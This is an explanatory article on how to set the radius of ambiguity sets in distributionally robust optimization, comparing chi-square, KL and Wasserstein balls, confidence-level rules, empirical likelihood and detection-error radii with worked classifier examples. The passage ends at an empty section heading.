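# Choosing the radius of an ambiguity set in distributionally robust learning

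## What an ambiguity set is and what its radius does

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a model, or any other decision, when the probabilities that determine its performance are not known exactly. The ordinary approach in machine learning fits a model to a sample of past data and assumes that future data will resemble it. DRO considers a set of distributions near the sample, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the model whose highest expected loss across that set is smallest. In most modern versions, the ambiguity set is a ball centred on a nominal distribution, usually the training sample itself. The radius limits how far the worst distribution may lie from the centre. For a classifier that errs on 5% of its data, choosing a radius of 0.1 in one common distance means preparing for an error rate of about 12%.

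*Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) calls Herbert Scarf arguably the first to take a distributionally robust approach. In 1958 Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand, and answered for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) points out that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined this way always includes implausible ones that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s several groups, including Ben-Tal and colleagues, turned to sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. That distance is the radius, and the user can adjust it down to zero, where the set contains only the reference distribution.

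### A minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

The source distribution produced the training data, and the target distribution produces the data the model is used on in deployment. For a hospital, the source might be last year's scans from one machine and the target next year's scans from three machines.

Write z for an example (an input together with its right answer), θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss that the model incurs on the example. Write P̂ for the training sample, a distribution that gives each of n examples the weight 1/n. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary approach, chooses the θ that minimizes the average loss on the sample:

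minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

DRO puts a maximum inside the minimum. With D for a distance between distributions and r for the radius, the problem is:

minimize over θ: [ maximum of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) over all distributions Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ r ]

For each model, distributionally robust learning finds the distribution Q in the ball that gives the highest expected loss. It then chooses the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. Papers in the field often describe this as a game against an adversary who sees the model and then picks Q.

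The inner maximum is useful even to someone who never trains with DRO, because it is a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the ball. It is guaranteed to bound the expected loss in deployment only if the target distribution lies inside the ball.

At radius zero, the ball contains only the sample, and DRO reduces to ERM. The effect of a large radius depends on the distance. For the Wasserstein distance, defined below, *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) shows that once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible outcomes, the set contains every distribution that puts all its mass on one outcome. The user is then preparing for the worst possible outcome, as in classical robust optimization, which ignores probabilities. The radius therefore sets how much DRO relies on the sample, from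 completely to not at all.

### Three distances

The chi-square and KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergences are f-divergences, which compare two distributions using the ratio of their probabilities. For the divergence of Q from P̂, the ratio is the probability under Q divided by the probability under P̂. The chi-square divergence is the average, under P̂, of (ratio − 1)². The KL divergence is the average, under Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio, measured in nats.

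Suppose a distribution has two outcomes, "wrong" with probability 5% and "right" with probability 95%, and these probabilities shift to 10% and 90%. The ratios of new to old probability are 2 and 0.947.

- Chi-square: 0.05 × (2 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.947 − 1)² = 0.0526
- KL: 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 nats

The same shift has a chi-square radius two and a half times its KL radius, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing which distance it uses. A chi-square ball of radius 0.0526 allows error rates up to 10%, while a KL ball of the same radius allows them up to 13.5%. Some papers also halve the chi-square divergence, so their radius of 0.05 equals an unhalved radius of 0.1. All chi-square radii here use the unhalved version.

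Both divergences are infinite if Q puts any mass on an input that P̂ lacks, because the ratio there has a zero denominator. A ball of any finite radius around a sample can thus only reweight the examples in the sample. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that, for data that vary continuously, the distribution that generated the sample may never lie in the ball, whatever its radius. This is a serious limit for a model that reads free text, where almost every input is new. Some other f-divergences, such as total variation, let mass move to unseen inputs but don't account for how strange those inputs are.

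Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, use pictures to show what goes wrong when a divergence does not account for how close outcomes are to each other. They represent a photograph by its histogram of grey levels, from 0 to 255. The nominal distribution is the histogram of a lower-contrast copy taken by a poor camera. A third picture is so dark that the scene is barely visible. Measured from the copy, the true photograph lies at a KL divergence of 5.05 and the dark picture at 2.33, so any KL ball large enough to include the true photograph also includes the useless dark one. Under the Wasserstein distance the order reverses, with the true photograph at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0. The KL divergence compares the pictures' pixel shares separately at each grey level, so it does not account for levels 100 and 101 being almost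 the same grey.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a sensor has recorded 20 degrees half the time and 22 degrees the other half, and in deployment it records 21 and 23 equally often. Each half of the mass travels one degree, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The chi-square divergence between the same two distributions is infinite, since neither new reading occurs in the sample.

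The Wasserstein distance averages how far probability mass moves, so a small amount of mass can move very far. Moving a thousandth of the mass by 1,000 degrees gives a distance of 1, the same as moving all of it by 1 degree. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) states the general fact that a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome, including one absent from the data.

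To use the Wasserstein distance, the user must first choose a distance between inputs. If the sensor's temperatures are recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, its shift is 1.8 instead of 1, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers the unit. With several features, somebody must also decide how many degrees of temperature equal one year of a patient's age, and photographs and sentences have no natural unit. The choice can also change the kind of set that results. Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the transport cost is 1 between any two different outcomes, however similar, the transport distance becomes total variation, which ignores how close outcomes are. Blanchet and colleagues give examples from regression and classification in which the transport cost of changing an example's label is infinite. Every distribution in such a ball has the same share of each label, so a hospital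 whose share of sick patients doubles lies outside the ball at every radius.

### The worst error in a chi-square ball

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 labelled examples wrong, an error rate p of 5%. How high can its error rate go inside a chi-square ball of radius r around those examples?

The adversary can only reweight the examples, and wants as much weight as possible on the 500 mistakes. All mistakes count the same, and so do all correct answers. Uneven weights within either group would use up distance without raising the error, so the adversary spreads the weight evenly within each. Call the new error rate q. Every mistake then has its weight multiplied by q/p, and every correct answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Put these two ratios into the definition of the chi-square divergence:

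p · (q/p − 1)² + (1 − p) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1)² = (q − p)²/p + (q − p)²/(1 − p) = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p))

The adversary may spend at most r. Setting the last expression equal to r and solving for q gives the worst error:

q = p + √(r · p(1 − p))

The formula holds until q reaches 100% at r = (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p = 5%. For larger r, the error stays at 100%.

| Radius r | Worst error | Weight multiplier, each mistake | Weight multiplier, each correct answer |
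|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 5.2% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 2.38 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 5.36 | 0.77 |
| 19 | 100% | 20.00 | 0 |

Because of the square root, even a small radius can raise the worst-case error substantially. A radius of 0.01 adds 2.2 percentage points to an error rate of 5%, and a radius a hundred times larger adds only ten times as much. At r = 19, the worst distribution consists only of the 500 mistakes. Probably no real deployment would look like that, but a certificate at that radius has to allow for it because the ball contains it.

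The distance also doesn't show whether the classifier does better or worse on the target than on the sample. Targets with error rates of 10% and 0% can both lie 0.0526 from the sample, since each rate is five points away from the sample's 5%. But a result in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that if the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the chi-square divergence of the new data is at least 0.0526, whatever else about the data has changed.

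The formula is a special case. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that for any loss the worst expected loss in a chi-square ball is at most

mean loss + √(r · variance of the loss)

and p(1 − p) is simply the variance of a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. (They use the halved divergence and write the radius as ρ/n, so r here is their 2ρ/n.) The bound is exact as long as the reweighting that attains it gives no example a negative weight. For the classifier above that condition fails only past r = 19. In general it fails sooner when a few losses lie far below the mean and the rest vary little, and the formula then overstates the worst case.

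With this version, the radius can change which model DRO chooses. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.3 on every example, while model B has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of them and 1.1 on the rest, for a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. ERM chooses B. The worst-case loss of A is 0.3 at every radius, because reweighting equal losses does not change their mean, while that of B is 0.2 + 0.3√r. DRO therefore chooses B when r is below about 0.11 and A when it is above, so radii of 0.05 and 0.2 select different models.

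If the loss only counts mistakes, the radius changes the certificate but does not change how classifiers rank. At every radius, the worst-case error rises with the error rate p until it reaches 100%, so a classifier with 4% errors never ranks behind one with 5%. DRO with a chi-square ball can change the choice of classifier only through a graded loss, such as the log loss used to train most classifiers.

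### Two gaps that one radius may have to cover

A training sample can misrepresent the deployment distribution for two largely unrelated reasons. The sample differs from its source distribution by chance (sampling error), and the source may differ from the target distribution (shift). Blanchet and colleagues make this distinction at the start of their review and separate both problems from contamination, in which the training data contain errors or outliers. They assign contamination to robust statistics, whose methods tend to discount the extreme examples that DRO would weight more heavily.

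Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. If the classifier was fixed before the 10,000 examples were collected, its measured error of 5% has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. In the formula for the worst error, a radius of 1/n, here 0.0001, adds exactly one standard error. With a million examples, the same protection would take a radius of 0.000001. A radius meant for sampling error should therefore shrink to zero, at a rate that can be derived from theory.

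Covering distribution shift can require a much larger radius than covering sampling error. If the error rate at the next hospital is 10%, the radius must be at least 0.0526 to cover it, more than five hundred times the radius that matches one standard error. Collecting more data from the first hospital does not reduce this minimum, and the sample contains no information about it. Blanchet and colleagues therefore call choosing a radius for shift "not purely a statistical problem", since it also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept.

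Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to vanish as the sample grows. Those guarantees treat DRO as a remedy for overfitting and do not address large shifts. The paper instead bounds the loss under a shifted target, using a Wasserstein ball. For ERM, the part of the bound that comes from shift is proportional to the distance between source and target. For DRO, it is proportional to the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, which falls to zero once the ball is large enough to contain the target. The DRO bound also includes a penalty that grows with the radius, so increasing the radius after the ball reaches the target only loosens the bound. These are upper bounds, so they show the tradeoff in choosing a radius but do not prove that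 DRO beats ERM in any given case.

Researchers do not always state which gap a published radius is for, and they disagree about how to choose one. Many statisticians and operations researchers treat the radius as a confidence level, making it large enough to cover sampling error with a stated probability. Kuhn and colleagues place Lam as well as Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong in this line of work, and *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) also belongs to it. Others treat the radius as a tuning parameter and pick it on validation data, as in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), where the certificate has to hold on at least 90% of the validation batches. Li and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how far the data will move and derive it from a known size of shift. *Learning Predictive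 Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach, fitting the radius to a high quantile of the next period's forecast error. The remaining view is that one should not choose a radius but report how far the data would have to move before the loss became unacceptable. The robust satisficing of Long and colleagues is closely related, since the user fixes a tolerable loss instead of a radius.

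## The radius as a confidence level: divergence balls and empirical likelihood

A pollster chooses a confidence level, usually 95%, and the size and spread of her sample then determine the width of the confidence interval. The confidence-level view sets the radius of an ambiguity set in the same way. The user chooses a probability and the sample determines the radius, so two teams with the same data and the same confidence level get the same number. Neither team needs validation data from another hospital or a forecast of how the distribution will shift. However, the guarantee concerns only the source distribution, so a radius chosen this way covers sampling error but not distribution shift.

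### A ball that contains the whole source distribution

The older rule makes the ball large enough to contain the source distribution. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) showed in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* that f-divergence balls arise naturally as confidence sets when the unknown is a list of probabilities. If the ball contains the source in 95% of samples, then in those samples the worst expected loss in the ball is at least as high as the expected loss under the source. This holds for every model at once, including one trained on the same sample, so the certificate is valid with a probability of at least 95%.

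Suppose that every example falls into one of k categories. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, restates the rule that, for a large sample of n examples, n times the chi-square divergence between the source and the sample approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius is the 95% quantile of that distribution, divided by n. There are k − 1 degrees of freedom because the k probabilities must sum to one, so only k − 1 of them can vary freely. The distribution's mean is also k − 1, so the divergence between a sample and its source is typically about (k − 1)/n.

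Suppose a hospital sorts the 10,000 examples, on which the classifier made 500 mistakes, into 50 kinds of scan and records whether the classifier was right on each example. This gives 100 categories and 99 degrees of freedom. The 95% quantile is 123.2, so the radius is 0.0123 and the worst error in the ball is 7.4%. The upper limit of an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 5.43%.

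The difference comes entirely from the sorting. If the hospital records only "right" and "wrong", there is one degree of freedom, the quantile is 3.84, and the worst error is 5.43%, the same as in the ordinary interval. Sorting the scans into 50 kinds raises it to 7.4%, although the examples and the classifier's mistakes are the same. If the sorting is fine enough, the rule fails. With 500 kinds of scan, if each of the 500 mistakes were equally likely to fall in any category, about 37% of the categories would contain none. Those categories have zero probability in the sample but positive probability in the source, so the source lies outside every ball of finite radius. With free text or continuous measurements, this happens from the start.

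### One degree of freedom

The user usually needs one number, the expected loss, rather than the probability of every category. Empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988, builds a confidence interval for a single number by reweighting the sample. Lam uses it to set the radius of an f-divergence ball, as do Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*. The chi-square distribution then has one degree of freedom however many categories there are, so the 95% radius is 3.84/n. For the 100 categories above, that is 1/32 of the older radius.

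The worst-case mean over this small ball is an ordinary confidence bound, because the worst expected loss equals mean + √(r · variance). To derive this formula, write the weight of example i as (1 + dᵢ)/n, where dᵢ is the adversary's relative change to that weight.

1. The weights must sum to 1, so the dᵢ sum to zero. The chi-square divergence is the average of dᵢ². The adversary may therefore choose any dᵢ whose squares average at most r, as long as no weight becomes negative.
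2. The reweighted mean loss equals the sample mean plus the average of dᵢ · (ℓᵢ − sample mean). Subtracting the sample mean inside the bracket changes nothing, because the dᵢ sum to zero.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √(r · variance). The adversary reaches the limit by making each dᵢ proportional to how far the loss on example i lies above the mean.
4. With r = 3.84/n, the worst-case mean is the sample mean + √(3.84 · variance / n), or the sample mean + 1.96 standard errors.

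The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96. By the central limit theorem, the sample mean lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean in about 95% of large samples. The lowest and highest means in the ball are 1.96 standard errors below and above the sample mean, so they are the ends of the usual 95% interval. For the classifier, this interval runs from 4.57% to 5.43%. The condition that no weight be negative hardly matters at this radius, because with 10,000 examples it fails only if some loss lies more than 51 standard deviations below the mean.

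Duchi and colleagues prove the same expansion for all smooth f-divergences, with an error that shrinks faster than the standard error. For small shifts the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so the matching KL radius is 1.92/n. Someone who mistakenly uses 3.84/n with the halved chi-square divergence gets a bound of 2.77 standard errors and a coverage of 99.4%, with no sign that anything is wrong. Duchi and colleagues write the halved version when describing their simulations, but their theorems require a scaling that matches the unhalved one.

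A 95% interval also splits its 5% failure rate evenly between its two sides, so when only the upper limit matters, as with a certificate, 5.43% is a 97.5% bound. Duchi and colleagues show that a one-sided 95% bound needs only the 90% quantile, 2.71. In this example, that gives a radius of 0.000271 and a worst error of 5.36%.

For a fixed classifier, there is no reason to use an ambiguity set instead of the ordinary confidence bound. The ambiguity set helps in training, when an optimizer searches for the model with the lowest bound. The formula "mean plus 1.96 standard errors" is generally not convex in the model's parameters even when the loss is, so the optimizer can get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a convex loss, the worst-case mean is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex. The formula can also rank a model below one that does no better on any example. Suppose model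 B has a loss of 1 on each of 100 examples, while model A has a loss of 1 on 99 of them and 0 on the last. The formula gives A a score of 1.01 and B a score of 1, because A's losses vary. The worst-case mean cannot exceed the largest loss, and it gives both models a score of 1.

### Why the bound holds although the ball misses the source

For continuous data, the ball has zero probability of containing the source distribution, yet the bound still holds in about 95% of samples. Treating the ambiguity set as a confidence set for the distribution therefore can't explain why the bound holds. According to Lam, the finding separates how well the set covers the source from how well the resulting decision performs.

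Suppose a clinic records 100 waiting times with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, while the true mean is 21. No reweighting of these 100 times equals the source distribution, but the adversary can raise the mean to 21 by giving slightly more weight to the longer waits. The chi-square divergence of this reweighting is (21 − 20)²/10² = 0.01, which is within the radius of 3.84/100 = 0.0384. The ball therefore contains a distribution with the correct mean, and the interval includes 21, although that distribution may be wrong about everything else.

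Lam proves that this is the general condition. The true expected loss lies between the lowest and highest means in the ball exactly when the ball contains a reweighting of the sample that has the true expected loss. So the relevant question is how far one has to move from the sample to get that one number right. Owen's theorem answers it. Twice n times the smallest such distance follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whether the data are discrete or continuous, provided the loss has a finite, nonzero variance. (Owen and Lam use a reversed KL divergence, which averages the log ratio under the sample. For the chi-square divergence, the factor of two drops out.)

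Lam's first experiment compares the two rules on a newsvendor who orders 30 units. He drew 30 demands from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, rounded to a grid of k values, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ball that covers the whole distribution gave intervals that contained the true expected loss 99.6% of the time when k was 5, and every time when k was 10 or more. The one-degree ball's intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time, about the same as the textbook interval. Since the user asked for 95% coverage, the first ball's bound is looser than necessary.

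The older rule is wasteful more because of the set's shape than because the set must contain the source. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023) point out that a ball requires the sample to be close to the source in every direction, while only changes that raise the expected cost matter. In the hospital, a sample with too many chest scans counts as a deviation even if the classifier is equally good on all scans. They instead use the set of all distributions under which the expected cost of a reference decision stays below a threshold, chosen so that the set contains the source with the stated probability. The set is unrestricted in directions that don't raise this expected cost.

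Their guarantee holds at any sample size, including small samples, where the central limit theorem may not yet apply. The simplest threshold they consider uses Hoeffding's inequality. For the classifier, it is 5% + √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 6.2%, regardless of how many kinds of scan the hospital distinguishes. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the loss, so Schuurmans and Patrinos prefer a sharper bound based on the sorted losses. A drawback of their method is that it uses part of the data to choose the reference decision, which leaves only the rest to set the threshold.

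### When the same sample also chooses the model

The argument for one degree of freedom assumes that the model is fixed before the data are seen, but training uses the data to choose the model. Among many models, the one that does best on a sample usually does so partly by luck, and 1.96 standard errors may not be enough to cover the gap between its performance on the sample and its true performance. The best argument for the older rule is that the guarantee of the whole-distribution ball holds for all models at once, so it does not have this problem.

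Lam measured how often the bounds held simultaneously for 20 order quantities. With samples of 20 to 80, the bounds from the one-degree radius all held 86% to 87% of the time for demand on a five-point grid, and 82% to 85% of the time for continuous demand. The bounds from the whole-distribution radius all held 98% to 99% of the time on the grid, but this radius does not exist for continuous demand.

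Lam enlarges the radius only as much as the set of decisions requires. For each decision, he divides the sampling error of its mean loss by the standard error and squares the result. For a single decision, this number exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. Lam replaces 3.84 with the 95% quantile of the largest such number across all decisions, which he estimates from the correlations between the decisions' losses in the sample. Two decisions with nearly the same losses have nearly the same sampling errors, so adding one to a set that already contains the other barely changes the quantile. If the errors of 20 classifiers were independent, 3.84 would become about 9.1, and the bound for a classifier with a 5% error rate would rise from 5.43% to 5.66%. In the experiments, the corrected radius gave simultaneous coverage between 94.4% and 95.0% on the grid, and between 92.8% and 95.7% for continuous demand.

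Lam's theorem needs the collection of losses to be simple enough that the central limit theorem holds uniformly over all of them. This is true, for example, when the parameters lie in a bounded set of fixed dimension and the loss changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the parameters. A network with more parameters than training examples is far from the setting this limit describes. In the extreme case, the network has zero loss on every training example, so the worst-case loss over reweightings of those examples is zero at every radius, whatever the network does on new data. It is safer to compute the certificate on examples not used in training, which is the assumption behind the 5.43% figure.

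Duchi and colleagues instead give a guarantee about the optimal value, the lowest expected loss that any model in the class achieves on the source distribution. One degree of freedom is enough, even though the search runs over all models, because small changes in the parameters near the best model barely change the expected loss. Re-optimizing after a small reweighting therefore has almost no effect, and to first order the optimal value changes as if the best model were fixed in advance.

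This guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the trained model, whose expected loss is at least as high as the optimal value. When the sample is large and the best model is unique, the gap is small compared with the standard error, and the same bound covers both. With a flexible model and limited data, overfitting can make the gap much larger than the standard error.

The upper bound's 2.5% failure rate also depends on the best model being unique. If two models tie for the best expected loss and their sampling errors are independent, either one can look too good by chance, and the bound fails in 4.9% of samples. Duchi and colleagues call the uniqueness condition stringent and leave a procedure that adapts to ties as an open problem.

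### How often the bounds hold in simulations

Duchi and colleagues tested their intervals on three problems whose true optimal value they knew or could estimate from a very large sample. The problems were choosing a portfolio of 20 assets, choosing order quantities for 20 items, and finding the value that minimizes a tail average (the mean loss in the worst cases, a common measure of financial risk). They tested the tail average on both normal data and heavy-tailed data, in which the chance of a value beyond t falls roughly as 1/t³. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the optimal value in 1,250 runs. The last column gives the results for the textbook interval, which uses the normal approximation directly, on the same heavy-tailed data.

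| Sample size | Portfolio | Order quantities | Tail average, normal data | Tail average, heavy-tailed data | Textbook interval, heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2% | 30.1% | 91.8% | 29.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 46.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 53.1% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | not run | 94.2% | 94.3% |

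With well-behaved data, the interval's 95% coverage is accurate from about 1,000 examples. Coverage is too low in small samples, and with 20 order quantities and 20 data points the interval misses the true value more than half the time. The heavy-tailed column is the most worrying, because a sample of 1,000 looks large and the interval still misses almost half the time. Duchi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to optimism that remains in the robust estimate. Much of the expected loss comes from rare, very large values, but most samples contain too few of them, and an adversary who can only reweight the sample cannot add any. The textbook interval did better on these data, which is a weakness in a method promoted for its robustness.

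A yes/no loss with 500 mistakes is a much easier case, since no single example can dominate the mean. The 5.43% for the running example is therefore trustworthy as long as the examples are independent. If instead each patient contributed two nearly identical scans, the 10,000 scans would contain about as much information as 5,000, and the radius should be twice as large. An interval with the uncorrected radius of 3.84/n would have coverage of about 83%. Duchi and colleagues derive the corresponding result for sequences in which the dependence between examples fades quickly enough. They restore the correct coverage by splitting the sequence into blocks and measuring how much the bound varies between them.

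### The KL radius as a rate of decay

An interval built by reweighting the sample also fails when the sample contains no mistakes. If a classifier gets all of 10,000 fresh examples right, its worst-case error is 0% at every chi-square radius. But a classifier with a true error rate of 0.03% would get them all right about one time in twenty, so a careful user would not claim an error rate below 0.03%.

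The calculation behind that number leads to another reading of the radius. If the true error rate is q, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals e^(−n·r) with r = −ln(1 − q), and r is precisely the reversed KL divergence between a sample without mistakes and a source with error rate q. The relation extends to samples with mistakes. By the Chernoff bound, a source with error rate q produces a sample with an error rate of p or less, for p below q, with a probability of at most e^(−n·K), where

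K = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The certificate is now the largest q for which K is at most r. The true error rate exceeds it with probability at most e^(−n·r), so the radius is the exponential rate at which this bound decays as the sample grows. Keeping the bound at 5% with 10,000 examples requires r = ln 20 / 10,000, or about 0.0003 nats. The clean classifier then gets a certificate of 0.03%, and the classifier with 500 mistakes gets 5.55%. Both guarantees hold at this sample size without the central limit theorem, because the reversed KL divergence stays finite when the source gives probability to an outcome that the sample lacks.

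Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, turn this into an argument for DRO itself. They define the out-of-sample disappointment as the chance that a decision's actual expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. They prove that DRO over a ball in relative entropy (KL divergence) around the sample is the unique least conservative procedure for turning data into a prediction and a decision while keeping the disappointment within a set limit. The argument derives the ambiguity set from a requirement that a user might plausibly have, whereas most arguments for DRO start with an ambiguity set and show that it has good properties.

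Their uniqueness result is compatible with the finding of Duchi and colleagues that all smooth f-divergences perform alike, because the two results concern different radii. At a radius proportional to 1/n, the ball contains only small reweightings of the sample, for which all smooth divergences have the same curvature once scaled. At a radius that stays fixed as n grows, the ball also contains distributions that differ a lot from the sample. The divergences assign different values to these distributions, and the KL divergence has the advantage because it matches the probabilities of misleading samples.

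A fixed radius is also a much stricter requirement than a fixed confidence level. If r stays at 0.0003 while the sample grows to 100,000 examples, the chance of disappointment falls from 5% to about one in ten trillion, but the certificate for a classifier with 5% errors stays at 5.55%. A user content with 95% confidence would rather shrink the radius and get a tighter certificate. Few people need to reduce the risk from sampling error to one in ten trillion, because the assumption that deployment resembles the sample is far more likely to fail.

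The optimality result covers independent examples, and *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Van Parys, 2020) extends it to other data-generating processes. The best procedure is still a DRO problem, but the data-generating process determines the shape of the ambiguity set. For correlated data, a larger radius may therefore not be enough, because the ball can have the wrong shape.

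### Radii from detection errors

Economists have a way of choosing the radius based on how easily one could tell two models apart, rather than on a confidence level. It applies when a policymaker has an estimated model of the economy and wants a policy that also works if the model is somewhat wrong. Kuhn and colleagues note that Hansen and Sargent adapted robust control, an engineering theory of controllers that work across a range of conditions, to such problems. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed using a detection error probability to measure how wrong the model might be.

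Suppose a statistician must decide whether the estimated model or the worst-case model generated the data, and she picks whichever makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks wrongly, averaged over the two cases. At 50%, the data don't help her tell the models apart. Near 0%, the data would already have revealed the worst-case model if it were true. The user picks a level such as 10% and guards against models whose detection error probability is at least that high. This is appealing because it seems pointless to guard against a model that the available data rule out.

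An example with two normal distributions shows how the confidence level determines the radius. Both have variance 1, their means differ by δ, and there are n independent observations.

- The data bear on the choice only through their average, which has a standard error of 1/√n. The two means therefore lie D = δ√n standard errors apart.
- The statistician's best rule is to choose the model whose mean is closer to the average. She errs when the average lands more than D/2 standard errors towards the wrong mean, which has a probability of Φ(−D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
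- A 10% error requires D/2 = 1.28, so D = 2.56.
- The KL divergence between the models is δ²/2 per observation, and nδ²/2 = D²/2 = 3.3 nats in total.

The 3.3 nats apply to the whole data set, so with n observations the radius per observation is 3.3/n. Fifty years of quarterly data give 200 observations and a radius of 0.016 nats per quarter, which allows the mean to move by 0.18 standard deviations. If quarterly consumption growth has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the policymaker should prepare for growth about 0.36 percentage points a year lower than the estimate, because being much surer would take two centuries of data.

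A detection error of 10% is a convention, like a confidence level of 95%. A detection error of 5% would allow a total of 5.4 nats, and 20% would allow only 1.4. The one-degree-of-freedom radius for 95% confidence totals 1.92 nats, which corresponds to a detection error of about 16%. For the classifier, a detection error of 10% gives a KL radius of 0.00033 and a worst-case error of about 5.6%.

Now suppose the error rate at the next hospital is 10%. That shift has a KL divergence of 0.0207 nats per example, so a statistician would need only about 160 labelled examples from the new hospital to detect it with a 10% chance of error. Over 10,000 examples the divergence adds up to 207 nats, so a ball set by any reasonable detection level would exclude this distribution, even though the next hospital may have it.

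## The radius as a confidence level: Wasserstein balls

Unlike a chi-square or KL ball, a Wasserstein ball can contain the source distribution even when the data vary continuously, because its adversary can move probability from recorded examples to unrecorded inputs. The radius needed to contain the source depends mostly on the dimension d, the number of measurements in each example. A record of a patient's age and temperature has two dimensions, and a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has 784.

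### Covering the whole source distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, gave the first rule for such a radius at a finite sample size. The user picks a failure probability β, say 5%, and the rule returns a radius at which the ball contains the source with a probability of at least 1 − β. As with the whole-distribution divergence ball, the certificate then holds for every model at once. For more than two dimensions and a sample that is not very small, the rule is:

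r = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ · n) )^(1/d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how often the source produces extreme values, which must be exponentially rare. In one dimension the exponent is 1/2, as for a standard error.

The exponent 1/d comes from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013), which bounds the Wasserstein distance between a sample's empirical distribution and the distribution it was drawn from. With this exponent, the radius barely shrinks in high dimensions as the sample grows.

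| Dimension | Data needed to halve the radius | Radius left after collecting 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 63% |
| 100 | 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 times | 95% |

Fournier and Guillin show that some sources really are this hard to cover, so a better proof would not remove the problem. Suppose the source spreads its probability evenly over a cube, and the cube is divided into as many equal small cubes as there are examples. By chance, about 37% of the small cubes contain no example, although the source gives each of them some probability. Turning the sample into the source requires moving probability into these empty cubes from outside, and a fixed share of it must be moved a distance comparable to the small cube's side. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the side of a small cube is 91% of the side of the whole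 cube.

If the source has only two possible values, the distance shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. It also shrinks faster than the general rate if the source is concentrated on a set of zero volume. This may be true of photographs, since most patterns of pixels never occur in one. The rule's radius still shrinks at the general rate, because its exponent depends on the number of pixels.

In 100 dimensions, the confidence level hardly affects the radius, even though the rule is meant to set the radius from it. Raising the level from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius by less than 1%, provided c₁ is at least 1.

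Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this radius over-conservative and advise users to choose the radius by bootstrapping (resampling the data) or cross-validation. The constants are loose, so the ball misses the source much less often than β allows, and the bound can hold even when the source lies outside the ball. The formula also depends on the training data only through the sample size. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) addresses this last problem by using a model to predict the radius from features of the data set. Its guarantee holds if the predicted radius is at least the distance between the source and the ball's centre with the stated probability. The difficulty is that nobody observes this distance outside a simulation.

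### Covering one average

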